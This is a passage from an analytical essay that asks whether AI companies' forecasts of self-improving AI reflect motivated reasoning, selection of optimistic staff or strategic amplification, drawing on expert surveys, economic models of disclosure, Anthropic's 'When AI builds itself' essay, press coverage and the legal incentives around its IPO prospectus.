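Forecasts inflated by motivated reasoning, unlike marketing, should stay high in private and when insiders can earn money by being accurate. They should also be more inflated for vague quantities, such as how much AI has sped up the whole company, than for definite ones, such as how many tests a model passed.

Their forecasts should respond more to good news than to bad. In experiments that Bénabou cites, people who received information about their own intelligence adjusted their opinions too little when it was unfavourable, and closer to the right amount when it was favourable. The bias disappeared when they were ranked at random. Fund managers similarly traded more confidently after a good year, but not measurably less confidently after a bad one. An AI company with this bias would bring its forecasts forward after a successful model but leave them unchanged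 after a disappointing one, so its old forecasts could provide evidence of the bias.

Outside review should help most when staff know about it in advance. Kunda reports that people who expected to justify their judgements were less biased if they knew this before seeing the evidence, but not if they found out afterwards. She also suspected, though nobody had properly tested it when she wrote, that a fear of being wrong could sometimes backfire, because people who think harder may just build a better case for what they want to believe.

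A motive for believing a forecast, like a motive for marketing it, doesn't make the forecast false. The experiments also don't show how much to discount it. The interview experiments moved people's estimates by about four to six percentage points. Years at a company might have a larger effect, but so might years of watching one's forecasts fail.

Motivated reasoning can even make someone more accurate. Whenever a true statement helped one side of a debate, the debaters on that side leaned towards the truth and their opponents leaned away from it. Someone who knew only a debater's side could guess which way they would lean, but would have to check the fact to know whether that was towards the truth.

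## How hiring believers shifts what a company believes

A company's forecasts can be too early even if nobody there is engaging in wishful thinking. People who expect AI to improve quickly have more reason to join an AI company than people who don't, so its staff are not a random sample of AI researchers. Some company researchers told Field and colleagues that this selection effect was one reason for their coworkers' confidence.

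*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, attributes a forecast partly to what the forecaster knows about AI and partly to traits that have little to do with that knowledge, such as general optimism. If optimists are more likely to enter the field, its members will predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge would.

### How far selection can move an average

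Suppose AI researchers everywhere estimate how long it will take to automate AI research (all numbers here are invented). Their median answer is 12 years, with a standard deviation of a factor of two, so about two-thirds of them answer between 6 and 24 years. They are all honest and reason equally well. The most bullish tenth, whose estimates are below about five years, then join AI companies.

If the estimates follow a bell curve on a scale where each doubling counts as one step, the lowest tenth lie on average 1.755 standard deviations below the middle. The average estimate inside the companies is therefore

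12 / 2^1.755 ≈ 3.6 years

The companies' average forecast for the arrival of automated research is now less than a third as long as the field's, although nobody has changed their mind. The researchers who stayed outside expect it in about 13.7 years on average, only slightly later than before, because the companies hired so few of them.

People also choose jobs for the pay, the colleagues or the city. If the correlation between joining and believing is r, the shift shrinks from 1.755 standard deviations to r × 1.755. With a correlation of 0.5, the average inside is about 6.5 years. It also depends on how small a share of the field the companies take:

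| Share of researchers who join | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10.7 years | 9.1 years | 6.9 years |
| A tenth | 9.4 years | 6.5 years | 3.6 years |
| A hundredth | 8.3 years | 4.8 years | 1.9 years |

Critics are selected too. If journalists who want a sceptical quote call people from the most sceptical tenth of the same field, the average answer they hear is about 40 years. The public would then follow a debate between people who expect 3.6 years and people who expect about 40, and might never hear from the typical researcher, who expects 12.

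The arithmetic doesn't show that the insiders are wrong. If researchers' estimates scatter at random around the truth, the insiders' average is too early by a factor of 3.4. But if the bullish tenth noticed something that everyone else missed, the insiders could be right.

### Funding, promotion and departures

Selection starts before a company hires anyone. If ten founders from the invented field pitch to an investor who backs the one with the boldest forecast, that founder will on average expect automated research in about 4.1 years, even if all ten are equally good at forecasting. The founder then has to recruit people who find the forecast believable.

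Promotion can select for belief again, because believers may work longer hours or propose more ambitious projects, and confident people are more persuasive. If the company with an average forecast of 6.5 years promotes a tenth of its staff to senior jobs, and the correlation between promotion and belief is 0.3, the senior staff will have an average forecast of about 4.7 years. Because senior staff also give the interviews, outsiders will hear a bolder forecast than the typical employee would give.

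Departures can move the average either way. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 20 expect automated research in 3 years, 60 in 6 years and 20 in 12 years. The average, on the same doubling scale, is 6 years. If half of the 12-year group leave because they no longer believe in the company's plan, the average falls to 5.6 years. If half of the 3-year group leave because the plan frightens them, it rises to 6.5. If both happen, the average stays at 6 years, but the company has lost half of the people with the shortest and longest forecasts. An outsider who surveyed the staff before and after would find more agreement the second time and might think that new evidence had changed people's minds.

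### What AI Impacts found in 2015

The clearest evidence of a gap between believers and other researchers is old. AI Impacts analysed public predictions of human-level AI that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, had collected, and compared people who worked specifically on AGI with other AI researchers. AGI was then a small subfield, and few people would have entered it without thinking the goal was achievable.

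According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2031 among futurists, 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers, and 2101 among everyone else. Grace (2015) reports in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher.

Selection could produce a gap of that size. In the invented field, if a tenth of researchers join with a correlation of 0.5, about 86% of them will have earlier estimates than the median researcher outside. But the AGI researchers might also have underestimated the difficulty of their own projects, as people usually do, or they might have known more. Grace tried to tell these explanations apart by the shape of the predictions:

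- If people underestimated their own projects, the AGI researchers' waiting times should all be shorter by a similar proportion.
- If selection was responsible, their predictions should look like the optimistic end of the other researchers' predictions.
- If they had expert knowledge, they should avoid certain dates altogether or agree more closely with each other.

The three patterns looked much alike, and each roughly fitted the data. Grace still found it hard to imagine that selection played no part.

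AI Impacts suggested treating the gap of about two decades as a rough upper limit on the selection effect, since most other likely biases would push in the same direction. That limit fails if expertise makes people more cautious, because the selection effect would then have to be larger than the gap to produce it despite that caution.

The data have other weaknesses. The forecasters had chosen to make their predictions publicly, and the predictions span at least 12 years. One person sorted the forecasters into groups quickly and probably already knew some of their predictions. There were only six futurists and six "others", so their medians are unreliable. Still, the futurists were as optimistic as the AGI researchers despite having no hands-on work to learn from, which suggests that such optimism need not come from doing the work.

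### What recent surveys find

More recent surveys have not found the gap that the selection effect predicts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute questions every month: 76 people from the AI industry, 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues compared each group with each of the others across all the questions about AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. They concluded that the groups mostly predicted similar futures, which casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company staff are unusually optimistic.

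But the panel contained few people from the companies that make the boldest claims. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited and 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave these employees' answers more weight in their overall results, but not when testing for differences between groups.

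This panel could easily miss a real gap, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose those 20 people are as far ahead of the field as the staff in the invented company with an average of 6.5 years, which is 0.88 standard deviations, and the other 56 are typical researchers. The industry group would then be only 0.23 standard deviations ahead. A comparison between two groups of 76 would miss that difference about 70% of the time on any one question.

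*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also found that people disagreed much more within groups than between them. When asked how likely AI was to surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the middle half of the AI experts gave answers from 5% to 20%, and the middle half of the economists from 7% to 20%. However, the "AI experts" group combined 27 industry employees with 25 policy researchers. The survey also took eight hours on average, which gave anyone with a demanding job at a leading AI company a good reason to decline, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed it.

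Superforecasters provide a different comparison because nobody selected them for believing in AI. They have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and experts on 69% of the forecasts. The superforecasters predicted less progress than the experts on 26% and more on 4%. If you picked one person from each group at random, the expert would predict faster progress about 55% of the time. Some gaps were larger. The median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, compared with the median superforecaster's 8%.

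By spring 2026 the superforecasters' dates were slightly earlier than the experts' on two central questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. If working on AI mainly attracted people with early forecasts, the experts should have given the earlier dates. But these experts again included economists and policy researchers, so we can infer little about OpenAI or Anthropic from this result.

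In a small pilot study on a question closer to self-improvement, METR (2025) asked AI forecasting experts and superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in AI development would be if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long research projects. The median was 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The two groups roughly agreed on what would follow if AI outperformed researchers in this way, but they could still disagree about when to expect that.

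None of these surveys separates the effect of selection from other differences between the groups, such as access to unreleased models, shares in an AI company or daily contact with believers. Company leaders' views differ from the experts' much more than the groups' views differ from each other. Murphy and colleagues noted that leaders of top labs predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, while the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario that came closest to such claims. Repeatedly selecting for belief would produce this gap, but so would better information or a stronger motive to exaggerate.

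### Selected for foresight

Insiders can accept this arithmetic and reply that the companies selected people who were right. Early recruits joined when few people believed that language models would keep improving as they grew. The models did keep improving, so the companies may have hired good forecasters rather than optimists.

Mainstream experts' past forecasts give this reply some support. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the post that this meant solving 5 problems out of 15, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. But the Institute had also found that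 experts and superforecasters were too cautious on three earlier tests.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%. That forecast could still prove accurate, but 80,000 Hours notes that the researchers' past estimates had been too pessimistic about progress.

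People who expect human-level AI sooner have done better in at least one case. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts for 2025 from a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate.

One correct bet is still weak evidence of foresight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 researchers have foresight and get 80% of their predictions right, while the other 900 are right half the time. If a company hires everyone who made one correct prediction about scaling, it gets 80 people with foresight and 450 who were lucky, so only 15% of its hires have foresight. Requiring five correct predictions would raise that share to 54% if the predictions were independent, but five predictions that all follow from the idea that larger models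 work better are closer to a single prediction.

An optimist also looks prescient whenever progress is fast. Someone with real foresight should be able to say which projects will stall as well.

### Evidence that could separate selection from foresight

Outsiders would learn most from forecasts that people recorded before they joined a company and again a year or two later. If selection explains the gap, recruits should arrive with early dates and change them no more than comparable researchers elsewhere do. If private evidence explains it, recruits should change their dates after they see the evidence, though the pressures of working there could also change them. A separate test, of whether recruits had better foresight, would compare the accuracy of the forecasts they made before joining with that of forecasts by equally qualified people who took other jobs.

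The Forecasting Research Institute has shown that such a record is possible. In 2026 it again asked 264 experts and superforecasters a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 that they had answered nine months earlier. On a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' larger rise closed about half the gap between the groups. This would happen if the experts had noticed something sooner, but also if both groups had absorbed the same hype. If enough panel members moved to AI companies between surveys, the Institute could make the same comparison for them.

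People who joined for reasons unrelated to AI forecasts would be especially useful to study. Some take a job for the salary while doubting the company's predictions, and others join when the company buys their employer. If most of them came to expect self-improving AI soon, selection for belief couldn't be the reason. A researcher would have to follow all of them, though, because a sceptic who was converted makes a better story than one who still has doubts.

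## The view that honest forecasts are amplified for effect

On this view, people at AI companies believe the core of what they say but choose their emphasis, timing and wording for effect (strategic amplification). They might do it to raise money, or because they want others to take a danger seriously. For example, someone who honestly expects AI to automate research can, without lying, lead with the most alarming outcome instead of the most likely one, put her doubts in a footnote instead of the first paragraph, or publish just before a vote on AI regulation instead of in a quiet week.

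The accusation is hard to refute, because everyone who writes for the public emphasises something. It can be tested if amplification is defined as leaving an audience with a stronger belief than the speaker holds.

### A temptation scientists know

In the summer of 1988, heat and drought in the United States made the greenhouse effect major news. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who was both pleased and worried, wrote in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* (1988) that scientists were in a "double ethical bind". The scientific method required them to state every doubt, but they also wanted to make the world better, which meant getting public attention. A 20-second television spot could reach 50 million people but left no time for caveats. He feared that if the next summer was cold and wet, scientists could lose some of their credibility and the public's interest.

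He said more bluntly in a 1989 interview with Discover magazine that to get coverage, scientists had to "offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and hardly mention their doubts. Each of them had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and he hoped that meant being both.

Critics often left out the last part. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, who accused scientists of exaggerating, attributed to Schneider the sentence "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about soundbites, not recommending exaggeration. One reader, commenting under Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005), still saw no substantial difference between the shortened quotation and the full one. But Simon's version clearly exaggerated the original.

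Schneider proposed two remedies. The first was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. He compared the climate to dice on which warming replaces some of the cold faces with warm ones, so no single hot summer proves warming. The second was to write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone could look up the caveats. This also lets outsiders test a claim by comparing the short version with the long one.

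The pressure can also lead scientists to understate what they believe. RealClimate, a climate science blog, discussed a "reverse double ethical bind", in which scientists play down the worst cases because they think people act only when they have hope. An AI executive who thinks talk of catastrophe will frighten customers has a similar reason to sound calmer than he is.

### What vague words can convey

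In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. Economists call this cheap talk, because the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. The listener knows what the speaker wants and allows for it.

This example uses invented numbers and a standard version of the model from *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky, 2024). A company knows what share of its research AI could do unaided. Outsiders think any figure from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and they want to estimate it accurately. The company wants them to believe a figure 10 points too high.

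Exact figures can't survive this. If outsiders took them at face value, a company at 40% would claim 50%. Outsiders would learn to subtract 10 points, the company would start adding 20, and so on. But the company can still credibly choose between "a little" and "a lot". Let x be the share at which it doesn't mind which of the two it says. Outsiders who hear "a little" will expect the middle of the range below x, which is x/2, and those who hear "a lot" will expect the middle of the range above it, (x + 100)/2. The company wants them to believe x + 10, so that figure must lie halfway between the two:

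x + 10 = (x/2 + (x + 100)/2) / 2

This gives x = 30. "A little" means less than 30%, and outsiders who hear it expect 15%. "A lot" means anything from 30% to 100%, and outsiders expect 65%. A company at 20% has no reason to say "a lot", because it wants outsiders to believe 30%, and 15% is closer to that than 65% is.

The outsiders are right on average, but they can't tell a company at 35% from one at 95%. If the company wanted them to overestimate by only 5 points, it could credibly use three categories, divided at about 13% and 47%. If it wanted them to overestimate by 25 points or more, they would learn nothing from what it said. This illustrates Crawford and Sobel's main result, that a speaker can convey more when the two sides' interests are more similar.

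The speaker's motive does not change this arithmetic. A researcher who wants the public to be slightly too worried, as a precaution, loses as much precision as an executive who wants investors to be slightly too excited. Both would do better if they could speak precisely and be believed. In the model, amplification also differs from pure marketing. Listeners can learn something from a speaker who wants them to believe a figure somewhat above the truth, but nothing from one who wants them to believe the highest possible figure whatever the truth.

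Comparisons can be credible even when praise isn't. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who has two products and doesn't care which one he sells. Buyers learn nothing if he calls both excellent, but he has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling them raises his chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. For the same reason, Anthropic's statement that Claude is better at running experiments than at choosing them may be more informative than its statements that AI is advancing quickly. The analogy is imperfect because Anthropic sells a programming tool and so has an interest in which skill people admire.

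### When silence should count against a company

Listeners can be much stricter about facts they can check. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100, and the seller can't lie on the label because buyers will count the apples later. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they should conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, even when it is low. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several facts to report, and called the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism".

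By this reasoning, if a company publishes the share of its code that AI writes but not the speed-up of its research as a whole, outsiders should suspect that the second number is less impressive. But silence can have innocent causes:

- The company may not know. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a test of a product sometimes gives no clear result, so a seller with a bad result can keep quiet and pass for one with an inconclusive result. The speed-up of a whole company is hard to measure, so outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has a poor figure or none.
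- The fact may be a trade secret. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sets apart information whose release could change a firm's future earnings. Details of how Anthropic trains Claude would help its competitors.
- The company may be confident enough not to bother. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a finding that the highest-rated restaurants didn't display their hygiene ratings, while somewhat lower-rated ones did so to stand out from worse ones.

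An AI company also has audiences that want different things, so the worst case isn't obvious. An investor should suspect that hidden data show slow progress, and a regulator that progress is dangerously fast. When Anthropic cut evidence from METR's public report, outsiders at least knew that METR had seen the evidence before reaching its conclusions.

People are usually less suspicious than Grossman's buyers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple version of this game in a laboratory. Players with private information disclosed it only when it was favourable, and many of the other players weren't sceptical enough when nothing was disclosed, unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of company announcements rarely get such feedback, so a company can benefit from leaving out bad news.

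Milgrom also showed that even fully rational buyers will hear only the most favourable of the true facts if they can take in just a few, because the salesman chooses which ones to report. A headline imposes a similar limit, since it has room for only one or two facts.

### Anthropic's essay and its own caveats

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is a good text to test for amplification because it contains both bold claims and their caveats. Its title describes full recursive self-improvement, but its second paragraph says, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." The title fits only the last of its three scenarios, which Favaro and Clark called "plausible" but did not consider the most likely. A title that matched their expectation would be something like "When AI does most of the work".

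The essay has the same pattern on a smaller scale:

| Prominent claim | Qualification | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers ship 8 times as much code as before | "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" | Main text, well after the introduction |
| AI can "reliably" complete tasks whose length doubles about every four months | "Reliably" means half the time, though the trend looks the same at 80% | Footnote |
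| Claude made a small training program run about 52 times as fast | The multiple depends on how inefficient the program was, and isn't a real-world training speed-up | Footnote |
| Claude chose a better next step than a researcher 64% of the time | The researcher had taken a detour in every case; where the researcher's move was already strong, models did better only about 20% of the time | Main text for the first part, footnote for the second |
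| Claude's code is "roughly at parity" with human code | "There isn't full consensus among staff" | Main text, but not the highlighted quotation |

The fourth row shows how much a footnote can matter. If researchers made strong moves as often as they took detours, a model with both scores would beat them only about 42% of the time.

The last row is the clearest case of amplification, because the same authors made the same claim twice on one page, based on the same evidence. In the main text, they reported what "many" staff believed about the code and expected it to be "better" than human code within the year. In the highlighted quotation, they left out the staff's disagreement and wrote "strictly better" instead of "better".

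Other details point the other way. Anthropic published the 20% result, which nobody outside the company could otherwise have known about, and a company that only wanted to impress people would have left it out. Another footnote describes the figure for Claude's share of the code, over 80%, as more conservative than the 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders had claimed in public, partly because the leaders had counted scripts and experimental code.

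If Clark still held the 60% forecast he had given a month earlier, the essay's word "plausible" understated his view. He had a co-author and 17 people had given feedback, so the cautious wording may have been a compromise. It may also have been strategic, since a company can lose credibility by sounding too confident.

### What the press carried

Reporters made some of the claims stronger. Fortune's headline for Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, included the claim that Anthropic "urges a global pause on development". Anthropic had written that it would be good for the world "to have the option" to slow or pause development, and that it expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Nolan explained that other labs would need to join and that AI had not yet reached self-improvement, so people who read only the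 headline got a bolder message than those who read the article.

Axios changed "could" to "will" in its opening line and left out the statement that "we are not there yet". It also called RSI "the likely next step", although Anthropic thought a different scenario was more likely. Scientific American quoted the "not there yet" statement but repeated the eightfold increase in code without the caveat. Anthropic didn't answer the magazine's question about whether it had overstated what its systems can do.

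A critic exaggerated too. The Huxiu commentary that called Anthropic's restraint persuasive reported the caveat about lines of code, but claimed that Anthropic had put it in a corner where readers would almost certainly skip it. The caveat is directly below the chart, in its own paragraph that begins "A caveat". The commentary also claimed that the first two scenarios took up less than two paragraphs and the third three pages, but the first two have seven paragraphs between them and the third has six.

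Most of the amplification therefore seems to have happened after publication, but Anthropic made it easy by choosing a title about something that hadn't happened and putting the eightfold figure in the introduction without its caveat. Anyone who regularly deals with the press could have guessed which parts reporters would use, as Schneider did in 1988.

Clark was open about wanting an effect. He told Axios that the best approach was "to socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming, and he wanted lawmakers to know about RSI before they began hearing about it in earnest. He clearly thought about audience and timing, but that doesn't show he exaggerated, because anyone who sincerely wanted to warn lawmakers would try to reach them early.

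### Forecasts that help themselves come true

A forecast about technology can affect the outcome it predicts, an effect studied in the "sociology of expectations". If enough people believe that AI will soon automate AI research, investors fund companies trying to do it, researchers leave other fields to join them, and competitors start similar projects to keep up. The technology may then arrive sooner than it would have without the forecast.

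This kind of amplification may have begun in 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the technology analyst Michael Spencer, who observed that the latest huge seed rounds (the first large investments in new companies) had gone to AI startups focused on self-improvement. It also lists Sakana AI's new RSI Lab among the projects that took advantage of the idea's sudden popularity. But Sakana had helped build the self-modifying Darwin Gödel Machine a year earlier, so it might have opened the lab anyway.

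This makes a successful forecast weaker evidence that the forecaster had good reasons. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a prediction of automated research by 2028 would come true 70% of the time if it was well founded and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio would be 7, so a reader who started out 50% confident that the forecast was well founded would be 88% confident after it came true. If the forecast attracted enough money to raise those chances to 80% and 50%, the ratio would fall to 1.6, and the same reader would end up 62% confident.

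Money can't make every forecast come true, because some problems can't be solved by spending more. A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If governments or companies respond to talk of self-improvement by slowing down, as Anthropic did with its two-week wait, the forecast may fail even though it was reasonable. Sceptics' forecasts can also affect the outcome, because investors who believed them would withdraw their money and slow progress. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating how much spending they assume, so that others can later check both the assumption and the forecast.

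### Private estimates against public ones

Amplification, unlike motivated reasoning, should create a gap between what people say in public and what they say in private. The best evidence would be a public and a private estimate by the same person, on the same question and from about the same date. If the private estimate was more cautious, the speaker amplified the forecast, and if it was bolder, the speaker played it down. If the two matched, the speaker was sincere, though perhaps wrong.

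No court filing, leaked memo or testimony appears to have revealed such a pair of estimates for the arrival of RSI. The closest thing is in Anthropic's own essay. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The figure in the introduction is 8, but it measures lines of code rather than output as staff judge it, so the gap doesn't show that anyone said something they disbelieved. Anthropic also published both figures and added that the true figure in March was probably somewhat below 4. But it chose the larger figure for the introduction, even though it trusted that figure less.

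The essay also quotes internal discussions, with the employees' permission. One employee wrote that people have the ideas and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If these remarks are typical, staff are excited in private too, though they also have doubts. But Anthropic chose which remarks to print, as Milgrom's salesman chooses which facts to report, so they may not be typical.

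Private documents also have audiences, so a manager who wants more chips may exaggerate in a memo as much as an executive does on a podcast. Internal plans would be more revealing, because a wrong number in them costs the company money. If a company publicly predicted that AI would replace its researchers by 2028 but budgeted for twice as many researchers that year, outsiders would have good reason to think it didn't fully believe its forecast. Public and private statements could also be compared for a critic who calls self-improvement a fantasy in a newspaper column but tells friends it has a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2030.

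## Whether the claims change with the audience and the penalty for error

Outsiders rarely see a company's private forecasts, but they can compare public documents that carry different penalties for error. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic described the pace of its own research in an essay, in safety documents and in a prospectus, the document a company must give to people who might buy its shares. A careless sentence could cost billions of dollars in a prospectus but little in an essay. If Anthropic exaggerates on purpose, its claims should be stronger where exaggeration is useful than where it is dangerous. If it sincerely believes its claims, they should stay the same in every document, even if they are inflated.

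### What a comparison can isolate

If one speaker makes two claims about the same quantity at the same time, only the reporting bias can differ, so dividing one claim by the other gives

claim A / claim B = reporting bias in A / reporting bias in B

Suppose a company tells investors that AI has made its research 3 times as fast, but tells a safety regulator 1.5 times. Its executives might believe the lower figure and double it for investors, or believe the higher figure and halve it for the regulator. The comparison shows that the company distorted at least one claim, but not which one. Matching claims wouldn't prove honesty either, because a company could exaggerate equally to everyone.

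The two claims also have to be about the same thing and date from about the same time. A claim from July and one from November could differ because Anthropic's speed-up changed in between.

Audiences also overlap, since investors and their lawyers can read Anthropic's safety documents and safety researchers can read its prospectus. A company that gave the two groups contradictory figures would soon get caught, so even an insincere one would probably keep its figures compatible and change the emphasis instead.

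### Why investors and safety reviewers pull in opposite directions

Investors may reward Anthropic for reporting a large speed-up in its research. According to Mowshowitz, the company claimed in its October filing that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement, so evidence of faster research is good news for the central part of its business plan.

In a safety document, a company that wanted to avoid extra duties would prefer a low estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its rulebook for managing dangerous capabilities, provides for risk reports and outside reviews of them. It also sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and crossing it can trigger burdensome duties. In its July safety document for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said the model had not crossed this threshold because it was "not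 close to substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers and had not caused a "dramatic" acceleration.

Anthropic partly controls this penalty, because it writes the policy, takes the measurements and decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4. Anthropic is also subject to a California statute, Senate Bill 53, which since January 2026 has prohibited developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every 12 minutes, on average, in the first nine months of 2026. The statute excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

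Errors in an essay carry a smaller penalty than errors in either kind of document, but Amodei's September essay still carried some legal risk. US law restricts how a company can promote itself while it prepares to sell shares, and Anthropic had already filed confidentially, so its lawyers had good reason to read the draft. A podcast recorded before the company planned to go public would be better evidence of what executives say when mistakes carry no penalty.

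### What the law punishes

The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* describes the S-1, the usual filing for a first sale of shares, as part due diligence and part sales pitch. The law gives companies a strong reason to keep the sales pitch accurate. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue without proving that anyone lied if the filing misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep the rest from being misleading. The company has very few defences, though its directors and banks can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. To sue over an essay or an interview, investors would usually have to prove that the speaker misled them knowingly or recklessly.

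Anthropic sold shares to the public for $81.3 billion. If they fell 10% below the offer price and a court blamed the whole fall on a false statement in the prospectus, buyers could claim up to about $8.1 billion. That liability gives the company a reason to check its facts as well as to avoid lying, so a factual claim in a prospectus is somewhat more likely to be accurate than most statements that a company's staff sincerely believe.

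Forecasts are harder to punish. A 1995 US law gives listed companies a "safe harbour", which protects a forecast if the company attaches meaningful warnings to it, or if the investors who sue can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection. The usual explanation is that a company new to the market has no public record for investors to check and is strongly tempted to oversell itself. Courts may still excuse a forecast in an IPO prospectus if specific warnings accompany it.

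The legal safe harbour for forecasts did not cover Anthropic's prospectus, but it can cover many of the company's forecasts now that it is listed. If Anthropic's predictions about self-improvement become bolder on investor calls without new evidence to justify them, the lower penalty for error would be a likely reason.

In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare that a sincere opinion in a prospectus is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A chief executive who sincerely believed in an inflated speed-up, and who explained the weak evidence behind it, would probably not be liable. For statements of opinion, the law therefore tests sincerity more strictly than accuracy.

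US authorities have punished false claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements totaling $400,000 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about how they used AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with misleading investors. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when human contractors were doing it. These cases concerned what a company's software was already doing. It would be much harder to prove that an executive who predicted AI would build its own successor by 2028 never believed it.

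### Why 93 pages of warnings prove little

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It told investors that, because its models now contribute to its research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a more specific danger from self-improvement, that models could pass their successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

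These warnings are weak evidence of what a company believes, because the threat of a lawsuit mainly discourages leaving dangers out. Investors can sue over a danger that a company omitted, but they have little to complain about if a listed danger never arrives. A company that privately thought self-improvement was a fantasy would have almost as much reason to include the warning as one that expected it next year. Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

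*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compared the lengths of the risk sections in company filings. Anthropic's had 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600. But the section by Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had 50,400, so a company can write a very long list of risks even if its technology doesn't threaten humanity. The content of Anthropic's section is more unusual than its length. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that few if any public companies had warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction.

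Mowshowitz read the same kind of material and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought Anthropic had played down the danger "quite a lot" for investors, mentioning the risk to humanity only briefly and treating the difficulty of controlling AI as an ordinary technical problem. Both readings can be right, because Anthropic said far more about catastrophe than other companies do in a prospectus, but less than Mowshowitz expected from a company founded to prevent one.

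A risk warning can get a company into trouble when it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Facebook had warned of possible misuse of users' data when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused it. The words "may" and "could" therefore carry some information. If Anthropic told investors that it might cross a threshold after its own measurements had shown that it already had, the warning could be misleading.

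Claims that benefit Anthropic are better evidence of its sincerity than its warnings are. If it told investors that its business depended on self-improvement while privately thinking self-improvement unattainable, it would risk a lawsuit and fraud charges. Mowshowitz's reading of the business plan, if correct, is therefore stronger evidence than the 93 pages of risks.

### What Anthropic wrote from September to November

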